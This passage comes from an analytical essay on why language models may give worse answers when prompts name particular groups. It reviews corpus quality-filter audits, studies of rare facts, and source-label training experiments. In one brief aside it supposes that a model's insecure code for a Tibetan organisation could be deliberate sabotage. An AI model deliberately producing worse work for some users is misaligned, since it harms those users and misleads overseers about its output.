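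Measuring the same ratio in several open corpora would give some evidence of how well a proxy works. If the ratio varied widely among them, there would be little reason to assume any particular value for a closed corpus. The sentiment results from Elazar and colleagues are mildly encouraging, since most terms had similar scores across their corpora. But all of these corpora were in English, and sentiment may be more stable than quality.

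A researcher can test the co-occurrence explanation on an open model by choosing perhaps 20 groups, fixing the search terms and grading rules in advance, and estimating each group's ratio in the training mix. They would then give the model the same tasks with each group cue and a matched control. If the explanation is right, groups with higher ratios should have larger gaps. With 20 groups, the correlation between the predicted and measured gaps would need to exceed about 0.44 to be statistically significant. The researcher should test both the base model and its assistant version, since post-training may have changed the gap.

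Three studies have each done part of this work, but none measured the quality of documents around a group's name and compared it with a model's answers on a task. Elazar and colleagues searched whole corpora for group terms, but they measured sentiment instead of quality and didn't test any model's answers. Kim and colleagues linked training text to accuracy but didn't study groups. Minder and colleagues checked the labels of a safety classifier.

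## What quality filters and corpus audits have found about groups

Developers grade web text on a huge scale with *quality filters*, which are rules or classifiers that score documents and drop or down-weight the low-scoring ones before pretraining. If we provisionally treat a filter's decision as a measure of quality, we can convert the share of a group's documents that it removes into a mention ratio. Several audits report such shares, some for documents that mention a group and others for documents written by its members, which may never name the group. The co-occurrence explanation is about documents that mention a group.

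### Documents that mention a group

C4 is a web corpus built from a crawl of April 2019. One of its filters deletes every page that contains a word from a blocklist of obscene and offensive terms. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared the corpus with and without this filter, which removed 30 million of 395 million pages. They counted 22 kinds of identity mention and computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each kind g and removal:

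PMI(g, removed) = log [P(g | removed) / P(g)]

The filter removed only about 8% of pages, so P(g) is close to the rate among the pages that stayed. Unless the fraction inside the logarithm is very large, it is therefore close to a mention ratio, with "removed" in place of "low quality". Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", were the most likely to be on removed pages, ahead of racial and ethnic terms.

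The researchers also read a small sample of the removed pages. Of those that mentioned "lesbian", 22% were inoffensive or non-sexual, and of those that mentioned "gay", 36% were. The blocklist therefore removed a lot of harmless text, but most of the removed pages with these words were of the kind it targets. The association between these words and sexual or offensive text is thus at least partly real. We can infer little about code from this, since a pornographic page contains no programs for a model to imitate.

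A more recent audit covers people's names instead of identity terms. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on pages from an August 2024 crawl and matched the names on those pages to a database that lists each person's gender and origin. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each of four filters removed. "Post-colonial" is the paper's term and includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

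| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list used for C4 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality classifier based on OpenWebText | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The word list and the toxicity classifier removed more of the women's mentions, and the quality classifiers removed more of the men's. With the OpenWebText classifier, the odds of removal were 0.81 for Western men and 0.49 for Western women, so the men's odds were 1.6 times the women's. This is probably because men and women appear on different kinds of page, which the audit pooled. Otherwise, we would expect naming a man to make a model's answer worse.

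Text about contentious subjects can also be better than average. For the Nvidia study *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on labelled web pages and applied them to more than 90 snapshots of Common Crawl, the public web archive that most of these corpora draw on. The content domain "sensitive subjects" had the third-highest share of high-quality documents. Most of its documents were news articles, which the researchers describe as well-written reports on topics such as war and protests.

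The category covers a subject rather than a group, but much of the English text about Tibet or the Uyghurs is plausibly news of this kind. If so, their web-wide mention ratio could be below 1, and the co-occurrence explanation would predict better answers for them. This mainly weakens the version of the explanation in which a model learns carelessness from prose and applies it to code. It doesn't show whether the few code files that name these groups are poor.

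The same documents also scored high for toxicity, probably because of the events they describe. A model could learn to associate a group's name with violence from careful reporting alone, which would support the inferred-badness explanation.

Dodge and colleagues compared an association in the corpus with a model's behaviour. In C4 paragraphs that mention "Jewish", 73.2% of the words that carry sentiment are positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". They then tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on a model trained on C4, with 294,000 questions that required a choice between people of two ethnicities, such as which one was the worse driver. Its answers favoured Jewish people and disfavoured Arabs.

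The researchers do not claim that the text caused the bias. They compared the corpus text about only two groups, which were among those the model treated most differently. With two groups, the text and the model would favor the same group half the time by chance. The sentiment difference also depended on the source. It was 7.5 points in C4 as a whole, 4.5 in its New York Times articles and zero in its Al Jazeera articles.

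### Documents written by members of a group

Who wrote the training text matters most when the cue to a person's group is how they write. Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on tweets to estimate the dialect of each page in C4. The blocklist had removed 42% of pages in African American English (AAE) and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The model may misjudge web pages, and it probably labelled some informal pages by other writers as AAE, but mislabelling alone is unlikely to explain a nearly sevenfold difference between AAE and White-aligned English.

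The filter OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020 is a simple classifier that learns from word frequencies to distinguish reference texts from random web pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt it with Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText as the reference texts. They used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers and compared each school's average with local statistics.

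Articles scored higher if the school was large or in a wealthy, educated or urban area. Each effect was modest. With the other factors held constant, the average score rose by one percentage point for

- a rise of 14 points in the urban share of the county's population,
- a rise of 17 points in the share of adults with a degree,
- a doubling of home values, or
- a quadrupling of the school's size.

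In the regression, these effects add up to a difference of about 12 points between a school in an entirely rural county and one in an entirely urban county where the share of adults with degrees is 50 percentage points higher and homes cost four times as much. But all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. An article's subject mattered more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food.

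Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, found the same influence of subject on a much larger scale. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, extracted what the creators said about themselves, and ran six quality filters and four English-language filters on another page from each site. Removing the 10% of pages that the GPT-3-style classifier scored lowest would have removed 33% of pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by realtors. Pages by news correspondents and game designers were among the most likely to score in the top 10%.

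Some results go against the idea that filters penalise amateurs or poor countries. Nearly all the filters favoured pages by individuals over pages by organisations, even on the same topic, although the researchers had expected the opposite. A country's economic output was not significantly related to its scores. However, the quality classifiers gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations.

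The language filters' decisions depended more on where a page came from. One filter, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages contained local names that the filter misclassified as another language, and others had text in two languages. A language filter could therefore remove an English page by a Tibetan organisation before anyone assesses its quality, which would make such pages scarcer in the corpus.

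### Poor text or merely different text

None of these results shows that the low-scoring text was worse. Gururangan and colleagues had no independent grades for the school articles, so wealthier schools may simply have published better ones. They did, however, compare the filter's scores with three other standards:

- **Factual reliability.** Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources received similar scores, with no significant difference between the two distributions.
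- **Essay grades.** On 12,100 essays from an English proficiency test, the correlation between the filter's scores and the examiners' was only 0.12. The question mattered far more, and essays about advertising scored exceptionally high.
- **Literary prizes.** Among Pulitzer Prize winners, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction and novels.

The filter mostly measures how closely a page resembles its reference texts. A home inspector's page is presumably no less accurate than a game designer's, but it has less in common with a reference text such as Wikipedia. The choice of method also changes the result. Lucy and colleagues built two filters from Wikipedia, one a classifier and the other a measure of how predictable a page is to a model of Wikipedia's text, and their average scores across topics had a correlation of only 0.38.

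Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) measured how often toxicity classifiers mark harmless queer slang as toxic. For *SLAyiNG*, they collected examples from social media, podcasts and subtitles, and kept only those that annotators considered harmless. The classifier used for Dolma marked 7.81% of them as toxic, and HateBERT marked 31.16%. Reclaimed slurs scored highest, but drag expressions such as "throw shade" could score as high. A corpus measurement based on either classifier would overstate how much toxic text surrounds queer groups.

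Low-scoring text helps explain a quality gap only if it is worse, not just different. If a classifier gives documents low scores only because they are informal, their solutions may be nearly as sound as those in other documents. Suppose 12% of these solutions are flawed, compared with 10% in high-scoring documents. In the example from the first section, the mention ratio of 2.7 would then raise the model's error rate from 10.4% to 10.8%, instead of from 18% to 26%. The model might still answer in a different style when the prompt names the group, but it would have little poor work to imitate.

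The filters in these audits are mostly old, and newer ones may make different mistakes. For example, the GPT-3-style filter gave first-person text lower scores, but such text should be common in the chats and forum posts that Dolma 3's classifier was trained to favour. Lucy and colleagues have released their data, so anyone can check how a newer classifier scores the same pages. DeepSeek's filters are harder to audit. In a survey of 55 technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of filtering for harmful content in the report on DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek used to develop R1.

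### How filtering changes the gap

Filtering removes poor text about a group but also leaves less text overall. Whether that loss creates a new problem depends on how well the filter recognises good documents about the group. The table uses the invented example, where a fifth of all documents are poor, to show what happens if a filter removes three quarters of the poor documents and one quarter of the good ones. In the last row, the filter also wrongly removes three quarters of the good documents that mention the group.

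| Filter | Documents that mention the group | Mention ratio | Errors without cue | Errors with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 poor, 12 good | 2.7 | 18% | 26% |
| Equally accurate for all documents | 2 poor, 9 good | 2.7 | 13% | 17% |
| Cannot tell good from poor for this group | 2 poor, 3 good | 7.9 | 13% | 26% |

The equally accurate filter roughly halves the gap, from 8 percentage points to about 4. It does this without changing the mention ratio, because poor documents become rarer everywhere. The inaccurate filter widens the gap to 13 points, because answers improve when the prompt doesn't mention the group, but 40% of the documents that mention it are still poor. This filter also removes 15 of the group's 20 documents, which makes the group scarce in the data.

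To tell which row is closer to reality, an auditor would need to know how often a filter removes good documents about a group and how often it removes other good documents of the same kind. The figures from Dodge and colleagues come close, but they describe the pages that the blocklist removed, not the share of all good pages about lesbians or gay people that it removed. Similarly, Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged 7.81% of harmless slang, but an auditor would also need its error rate on other harmless sentences from the same sources.

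Filters may also cause less of the scarcity than their removal rates suggest. C4's blocklist removed 42% of pages in AAE, and 0.07% of the remaining pages were in AAE, so the share before the blocklist must have been about 0.11%. Pages in AAE were already very rare, either because the crawl contained few of them or because C4's other filters had removed them.

Quality filters don't reliably remove hostile text either. The Wikipedia-based classifier that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% or 93.5% (the paper gives both figures) of those that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. The OpenWebText classifier kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones, which would increase the flagged share by about a quarter. Such a filter could weaken a group's association with careless writing while strengthening its association with abuse.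 Any remaining gap would then be more likely to come from inferred badness.

More text about a group isn't necessarily an improvement, as a second experiment by Veloso and colleagues suggests. They took models with up to a billion parameters, trained on 25 different corpora, and measured how well each predicted the slang in *bits per byte*:

bits per byte = −log₂ p(text) / number of bytes in the text

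Veloso and colleagues compared how well the billion-parameter models predicted queer slang, measured in bits per byte (lower is better), with the models' scores on WinoQueer, a test of bias against LGBTQ+ people. Models that predicted the slang better tended to be more biased, with a correlation of −0.34 between bits per byte and bias. The 95% interval runs from −0.67 to 0.07, so there may be no relationship. Veloso and colleagues suspect that the corpora with more queer slang also contain more stereotypes, often written by people outside the community.

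They then continued training OLMo-1B, another billion-parameter model, on their own harmless examples. Its predictions of the slang improved by 0.27 bits per byte, and its bias score fell. Adding good text about a group may therefore reduce both the scarcity of text about that group and the model's bad associations with it, although WinoQueer measures stereotypes, not whether answers are correct.

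## Separating scarce data from low-quality co-occurrence

When Veloso and colleagues trained a model on harmless queer slang, they increased both the amount and the average quality of its training text about the group. An improvement after this training can't show which of the two the model had lacked. The scarcity and co-occurrence explanations predict different results, but only for some groups and some tasks.

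### Facts that appear in few documents

During pretraining, each document changes a network's parameters only slightly. A fact that appears in thousands of documents changes them thousands of times, but a fact that appears in only three may change them too little for the model to use it.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2022) measured this effect by counting relevant training documents. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, these were the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The 176-billion-parameter open model BLOOM answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about 10 such documents existed, and over 55% when about 10,000 did. Human annotators with access to the background text did best on the questions with few such documents, so those questions weren't simply harder.

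Kandpal and colleagues then tested whether the documents caused the difference. They took 100 questions from each frequency range, deleted every relevant document from the web corpus C4 (about 30% of the corpus), and trained a new 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. Compared with a model trained on all of C4, the new model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did poorly on questions that originally had few.

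The number of documents that mention a subject is a poor substitute for the number that mention both the subject and the answer. Among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, mentions of the subject alone no longer predicted accuracy. A group's name can therefore appear very often in the pretraining data without the model learning a particular fact about the group.

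Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, found a frequency effect in arithmetic, which is a skill rather than a store of facts. They gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, two worked examples and then multiplication problems. It solved 36% of the problems, and its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first factor was among the most frequent tenth in the pretraining data than when it was among the least frequent tenth. On addition problems, it solved 88%, and the corresponding difference was 17 points.

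Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes the difference in accuracy, and frequent numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. Even their "rare" numbers appeared millions of times in the training data. The difference disappeared in the easiest task, converting decades to years, once the prompt contained eight examples. Frequency apparently stops mattering when a model has a rule that works for any number.

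The amount of text about a country is closely related to its wealth. In *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) found a correlation of 0.82 between how often a country's name appeared in the training data of BERT, an early language model, and the country's economic output. When they hid country names in Wikipedia sentences, BERT correctly guessed 42% of the frequent names and 26% of the rare ones. Some of this difference may arise because BERT tends to guess frequent names, since ten countries made up a quarter of all its guesses.

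*Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) also found that countries with larger economies were more visible in five newer collections of images and text. But Lucy and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's economic output and the quality scores of its websites. The amount and quality of text about a group may therefore vary independently, which would let researchers test their effects separately.

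### Rare facts in newer models

Larger models haven't eliminated the effect. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) had three models write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, then checked each claim against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 74% to 88% of GPT-5's claims about the most viewed subjects and 50% to 63% of those about the least viewed, depending on the type of subject. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 53% to 72% and 25% to 43%.

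Obscure subjects have short articles, so some of the unsupported claims may be true. When the checker could also use related pages, GPT-5's drop shrank from 14–25 points to 8–14. However, the extra pages lowered its scores on popular subjects and may have caused errors in the checking. Comparing the river lengths GPT-5 gives with a database avoids this problem. Its typical error rose from 51 km for the most popular rivers to 99 km for the least popular, even though popular rivers are generally longer. Location had no consistent effect, and GPT-5 was more accurate about African rivers than European ones.

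In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) examined whether models lack rare facts or fail to retrieve them, testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the article up to that point, and as recalled if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of facts from the least viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most viewed fifth. Without reasoning first, it recalled 63% of the stored facts from the least viewed pages and 85% from the most viewed. Reasoning narrowed this gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

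Wikipedia is a favourable case, because developers value it as training data. A fact that appears only in a few forum posts may be missing altogether. Still, the results offer another possible explanation for the unused knowledge that Zhang and colleagues found in Llama 3.3, since scarce data can produce that pattern just as low-quality co-occurrence can.

A model can also look facts up. When Kandpal and colleagues put the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer into the prompt, the frequency effect reversed and models did best on rare questions. When a search program had to find the paragraph, it had slightly more trouble with rare facts. This problem persists in newer systems:

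- In *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026), the open model Mixtral with retrieval scored 67% on frequent items and 57% on the rarest.
- *With Argus Eyes* (2026) concludes that retrieval programs have their own systematic weakness with rare names.
- *Think Before You Link* (2026) tested whether models could identify which entity a name refers to. Retrieval improved an 8-billion-parameter model's results by 3.8% overall and by 18.8% for entities with sparse database records, but failed retrieval accounted for 72% of the remaining errors.

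### Questions about a group and tasks that only name it

Suppose a task requires a general skill, which the model applies correctly with probability s, and m facts about a group. If the model recalls each fact independently with probability k(n), where n is the number of training documents that state it, then

P(correct) = s · k(n)^m

Suppose s is 1 and k(n) is 0.9 for a well-known group and 0.6 for an obscure one. The model then has a 73% chance of correctly answering a tax law question that requires three facts about the well-known group, and a 22% chance for the obscure one. A login form requires no such facts, so m is 0 and n has no effect. The model learned to write login forms from files about other things. In the hidden-quality formula, by contrast, the group's name can make even the login form worse.

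Some tasks that look generic require knowledge about a particular group. For example, many Tibetans have no surname, so a signup form for a Tibetan organisation shouldn't require one. A model that doesn't know this may write a form that some users can't complete. Scarce training data about Tibetans would explain that mistake, but it wouldn't explain why the form stores passwords without hashing them.

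A rare word may also interfere with a general skill. Chang and Bergen report that models make more errors in matching verbs to their subjects when the examples are infrequent. In that task, the rare word is part of the grammar the model has to get right, just as the rare numbers Razeghi and colleagues studied are part of the calculation, whereas a name in a system prompt need not be part of the code.

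### Crossing frequency with quality

To represent how little a model can learn from a rare name, we can assume that it starts with c imaginary documents of average quality for every group:

P(low | g) = (a + c · p) / (n + c)

Here n is the number of documents that deal with the task and mention the group, a is how many of those are poor, and p is the share of poor documents overall. If n is small, the estimate stays near p.

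The next table uses the error rates from the first section's invented example, in which the model errs in 18% of cases without a group cue. It sets c to 100, also an invented value. Frequent groups appear in 2,000 relevant documents and rare groups in 20. The poor share is 40% where the surrounding text is poor, 10% where it is good, and 20% overall.

| Mentions and surrounding text | Candidate group | Generic task: errors under co-occurrence | Generic task: errors under scarcity | Questions about the group under scarcity |
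|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many, poor | Minecraft players | 25.6% | 18% | Few errors |
| Many, good | Astronomers | 14.2% | 18% | Few errors |
| Few, poor | Players of an obscure video game | 19.3% | 18% | Many errors |
| Few, good | Malacologists (who study molluscs) | 17.3% | 18% | Many errors |

The candidate groups are guesses that researchers would have to confirm by counting and grading documents. Their advantage is that few people are hostile to any of them, so the inferred-badness and directive explanations predict no gap. The tasks must state every requirement, because otherwise a model may reasonably write a simpler program for a group of Minecraft players.

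Comparing the two frequent groups is the most efficient test. If the invented numbers were right, about 190 responses per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them, while the two rare groups would require about 5,900 each. Questions about a group are less useful for testing the co-occurrence explanation, because low-quality text could also contain false statements that the model repeats.

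Tibet is probably common in news and rare in code, so it could belong in different rows for an essay and a login form. Counts also depend on the search method. *LMEnt* (2025) presents a tool for finding passages about a given entity, and reports that it finds more matches than exact-name search does for classes that contain 99.7% of the entities in Wikipedia.

When a model's training data isn't public, an open corpus may be a reasonable guide to which facts are rare in it. Kandpal and colleagues compared document counts for trivia questions across five mostly English corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. They didn't compare the quality of the documents, which may vary more between corpora.

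If Tibet is rare in code, neither explanation in its simple form predicts a gap of several points on CrowdStrike's tasks. The co-occurrence explanation would require the model to transfer associations from prose to code, or from another name to Tibet.

### Model size, added facts and kinds of error

Larger models store more rare facts. In the Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts a model failed to store fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. A gap caused by scarcity should therefore shrink as models grow, at least once they are large enough to do the task. Below that size, a model may fail on frequent and rare items alike, which could be why Razeghi and colleagues found smaller gaps in smaller models.

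How much model size helps is uncertain. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that BLOOM would need over 10^18 parameters to match people on rare questions. That estimate now looks too pessimistic, since far smaller models store nearly all the facts Calderon and colleagues checked, although the two studies used different tests.

If the co-occurrence explanation is right, larger models should be better at estimating a document's quality from its context, so the gap between groups should persist or grow with model size. In Codex, the performance gap between buggy and clean prompts grew with model size. The best test would compare base models of several sizes trained on the same data.

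If scarce data causes the gap, adding the missing facts to the prompt should close it. But a well-written paragraph about the group may also improve the answers, whatever facts it contains, because the model may imitate the quality of the writing. To separate these effects, a researcher can test three paragraphs of equal length: one that states the facts in polished prose, one that states the same facts carelessly, and a polished one about something else. If the model lacks facts, both paragraphs with the facts should help. If it imitates quality, both polished paragraphs should help. The researcher should put the paragraphs into the prompt by hand, because a retrieval program may fail on the same groups that the model answers worse.

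Scarce data can make a model omit facts and, depending on the model, can also make more of its statements false. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured what share of the known facts about an entity a model could state (recall) and what share of its statements were correct (precision). From the most to the least popular entities, GPT-5.4's recall fell from 47% to 34%, while its precision rose from 62% to 69%. It omitted more facts, but a smaller share of its statements were false. DeepSeek V3.2's recall fell from 47% to 35% and its precision from 48% to 37%, so it omitted more facts and a larger share of its statements were false.

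If a model imitates the documents that mention a group, it should reproduce the habits of careless writers in roughly the same mix as in those documents. R1 wrote secret values into the code for CrowdStrike's Tibetan financial institution. Knowing more about Tibet would not have prevented that, so the flaw fits imitation better than scarce data, though deliberate sabotage could look the same.

### Rare names that borrow a familiar association

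The table assumes that a model treats a rare name like an average one, but the model may instead treat it like a similar, more familiar name. *RPDR* (2026) notes that language models tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones. Zhou and colleagues found an early version of this in BERT, which named China, India and Brazil as the poorest country in the world. They also found that BERT's internal representation of France's name was very similar to those of 21 other countries, while Haiti's was very similar to those of 59. Frequency explained only 8% of the variation in average similarity, so other factors matter too.

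The formula can include this kind of borrowing if p is the share of poor documents for the familiar name instead of the overall share. Suppose that malacologists appear in 20 documents, of which 10% are poor, but the model treats them like a group whose documents are 60% poor. P(low) is then (2 + 60)/120, or 52%, and the error rate is 31% instead of the table's 17.3%. In this hybrid case, scarcity makes the model rely on another name, and poor text around that name makes the answers worse. Someone who counted only documents about malacologists would expect a small improvement.

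To test for borrowing, a researcher could put many names into identical sentences and find which familiar names the model represents most similarly to the rare one. If the model is borrowing, the gap should follow the mention ratio of those familiar names more closely than the rare group's own ratio. The resemblance may come from spelling, because tokenizers often split rare names into pieces. BERT's tokenizer, for example, splits "Andorra" into "And" and "orra".

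Invented place names would be a useful control, because no training documents describe the places. If many invented names lowered code quality as much as "Tibet" does, poor text about Tibet would not be needed to explain the gap. If only invented names that resemble particular familiar names had this effect, it would more likely come from associations with those familiar names.

Borrowing might also be easier to fix than a bad association with the group itself. Zhou and colleagues continued training BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia sentences for each of 20 countries. Its accuracy in restoring those countries' names rose by 13%, but fell by 3% for other countries. If a model writes worse code for a rare group because it confuses the group with another, training it on ordinary sentences like these might improve the code, even though they contain none. Zhou and colleagues tested only whether BERT could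 restore country names.

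## Experiments on whether models learn which sources are reliable

The co-occurrence explanation requires a model to learn which contexts tend to contain worse text, and to write worse text when a prompt contains one of them. Researchers have tested both abilities by training models on text whose quality they control. Most of these experiments use an explicit label, such as a source's name at the start of each document.

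### Two news sources that disagree

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) finetuned the 175-billion-parameter base version of GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave different accounts of what each chatbot does. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also contained unsourced descriptions, which agreed with one of the two sources. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots do.

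| How often TechNews was right in training | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The bottom row is the control, since neither source was more reliable. With so few test chatbots, the 60% may be due to chance, or GPT-3 may be slightly biased towards TechNews on a technical subject.

When TechNews is right 75% of the time, BusinessNews supplies 75% of the wrong descriptions and 25% of the right ones, which is a mention ratio of 3. The invented example in the first section had a ratio of 2.7, so GPT-3 learned an association about that strong from descriptions of 40 chatbots.

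However, the model only had to recall a description. When the researchers asked it to act on the more reliable description, their early results were inconclusive. The test questions also didn't name a source, so the experiment shows that the model gave more weight to information from TechNews, but not that mentioning BusinessNews in a prompt would make its answers worse.

### Tags without a meaning

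GPT-3 had already learned the words "tech" and "business". Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) avoided this problem in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by using random strings as tags. They gave famous people random aliases and finetuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on questions and answers about the aliases. The data also included tagged definitions that linked an alias to a person. One tag marked definitions that agreed with the answers, and the other marked definitions that contradicted them.

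In a second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, but no questions or answers. It then answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. When half the definitions with each tag were correct in the first stage, the tag made no difference, and the effect grew as the tags became more informative.

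The test questions contained the alias but not the tag, so the tag must have changed how much the model learned from each definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning*. Gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the parameters, may explain it. Definitions with the reliable tag had gradients more similar to those for questions about the same person, so learning such a definition should improve the answers more.

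If most text that mentions a group is unreliable, a model may learn less even from the reliable documents about that group. The hidden-quality formula doesn't cover this possible harm. The resulting gap would look like one caused by scarce data, even though the corpus contains the facts.

As a control, the researchers also gave some second-stage definitions a third tag that the model had never seen. On direct questions about whom an alias stood for, the model did better with this new tag than with the reliable one. The researchers couldn't explain this, and the model did better with the reliable tag when they combined the two stages. The experiment provides good evidence of a difference between the two familiar tags, but less evidence that a reliable tag is better than no tag.

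### Junk data and source labels

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies and estimated how many bits of factual information the models stored per parameter. In one experiment, an eighth of the training tokens came from useful biographies, whose facts each appeared 100 times. The rest came from biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared in training. Adding these other biographies reduced the models' capacity for useful facts by a factor of up to 20, compared with training on the useful biographies alone.

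Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of 2. When each fact appeared 300 times instead of 100, the token eliminated the loss. Marking the junk instead also worked, and that setup is closer to a group whose name appears mostly in poor text.

But the junk biographies were as accurate and well written as the useful ones. They were junk only because their facts were too rare to learn. When the junk repeated facts about only 1,000 people, it did no harm. The experiment shows that a label can help determine what a model stores, but it doesn't test whether the model imitates bad work.

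### Web addresses in pretraining

A more realistic label is the address of the website a document came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's address before each document for the first 90% of pretraining and left it out for the rest. With this method, called MeCo, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, the same as a standard model trained on 240 billion tokens.

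The researchers also put a web address before the test questions, which comes closer to testing the co-occurrence explanation. They compared the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts, with that of Fact Monster, a trivia site. The table gives the MeCo model's accuracy without worked examples in the prompt.

| Address before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | Average |
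|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 | 54.0 |
| 4chan | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 52.3 |
| Fact Monster | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 | 57.4 |

The same model answered the same questions better or worse depending on an irrelevant address. If each average is based on 4,000 independent answers, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The 5.1-point difference between the two sites is then much larger than chance would explain, but the 1.7-point loss from the 4chan address alone could be due to chance. That loss is the more relevant result for a group associated with poor text. The researchers trained only one model of this kind and didn't study post-training.

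Addresses affected a standard model much less. Invented addresses chosen to suit each task raised the MeCo model's ten-benchmark average from 56.7% to 57.2%, but raised the standard model's only from 55.7% to 55.8%. Training on ordinary text seems to have done little to make the standard model's answers depend on an address. However, its text was less toxic after Wikipedia's address, so it had learned some association between the address and a kind of text. Gao and colleagues also cite earlier work in which phrases like "according to Wikipedia" improved models' performance.

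Models learn faster with MeCo, but that alone isn't evidence that they learn about quality. Replacing each address with a random string gave the same benchmark average, so the model needed only to know which documents came from the same source. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sources, or may just organise the corpus better without learning which sources are good.

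Labelling training documents by quality has had mixed results. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with full web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one given standard training on 100 billion, while quality scores and topic labels had no noticeable effect. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) then found that more precise quality scores do help. Its 1.5-billion-parameter models averaged 46.7% on nine benchmarks with no label, 46.6% with a three-level score and 47.3% with a score at least ten times finer.

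These scores rated educational value from 0 to 5, and the corpus contained only documents that scored about 3 or higher. The three-level label therefore distinguished good documents from very good ones, so its failure doesn't show that a model would ignore a difference between good and poor text. Fan and colleagues also added the same five new tokens to every document. These tokens carried no information about the document, but the model's attention to them came to reflect the document's quality. This suggests that a model can sort documents by quality without labels.

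### Why a model learns a useful cue

A cue that predicts quality also predicts the text that follows, so using it lowers the training loss. For a cue c and following text x, the average saving in bits is the mutual information between them:

saving = Σ P(c) · Σ P(x | c) · log₂ [P(x | c) / P(x)]

The outer sum covers the cue's possible values, and the inner sum covers the possible texts. The cue can be a group's name rather than a deliberate label, but the saving may then be very small.

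In the first section's invented example, an explicit label of "poor" or "good" would save 0.10 bits per document in predicting whether the solution is flawed. The group's name would save 0.03 bits in a document that mentions it, but only 2% of documents do, so the average saving is about 0.0006 bits, or roughly 1/180 of the saving from the label. Quality affects much more of a document than one flaw, so the real savings would be larger for both cues. Training would still push the model much less strongly to learn the name's association with quality than the label's.

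A model trained without labels has to learn from weaker evidence. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) studied this with artificial languages. They generated sequences from 32 possible grammars, trained some models with labels that identified the grammar fully or partly, and tested all the models without labels.

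The models trained without labels were better at inferring the grammar from short prompts. Given five tokens, they completed 81% of sequences grammatically, compared with 7% for models trained with three of the five labels and 0% for models trained with all five. With 25 tokens, all the models scored between 82% and 88%. The models trained with labels apparently hadn't needed to learn to infer the grammar from a few tokens.

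This result favours the co-occurrence explanation because commercial models mostly learn from text without source labels. They may well have learned to infer a document's source, and therefore its likely quality, from small clues. However, the grammar produced every token in these artificial sequences, whereas many documents contain a group's name for reasons unrelated to the documents' quality.

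### Unreliable sources in the prompt

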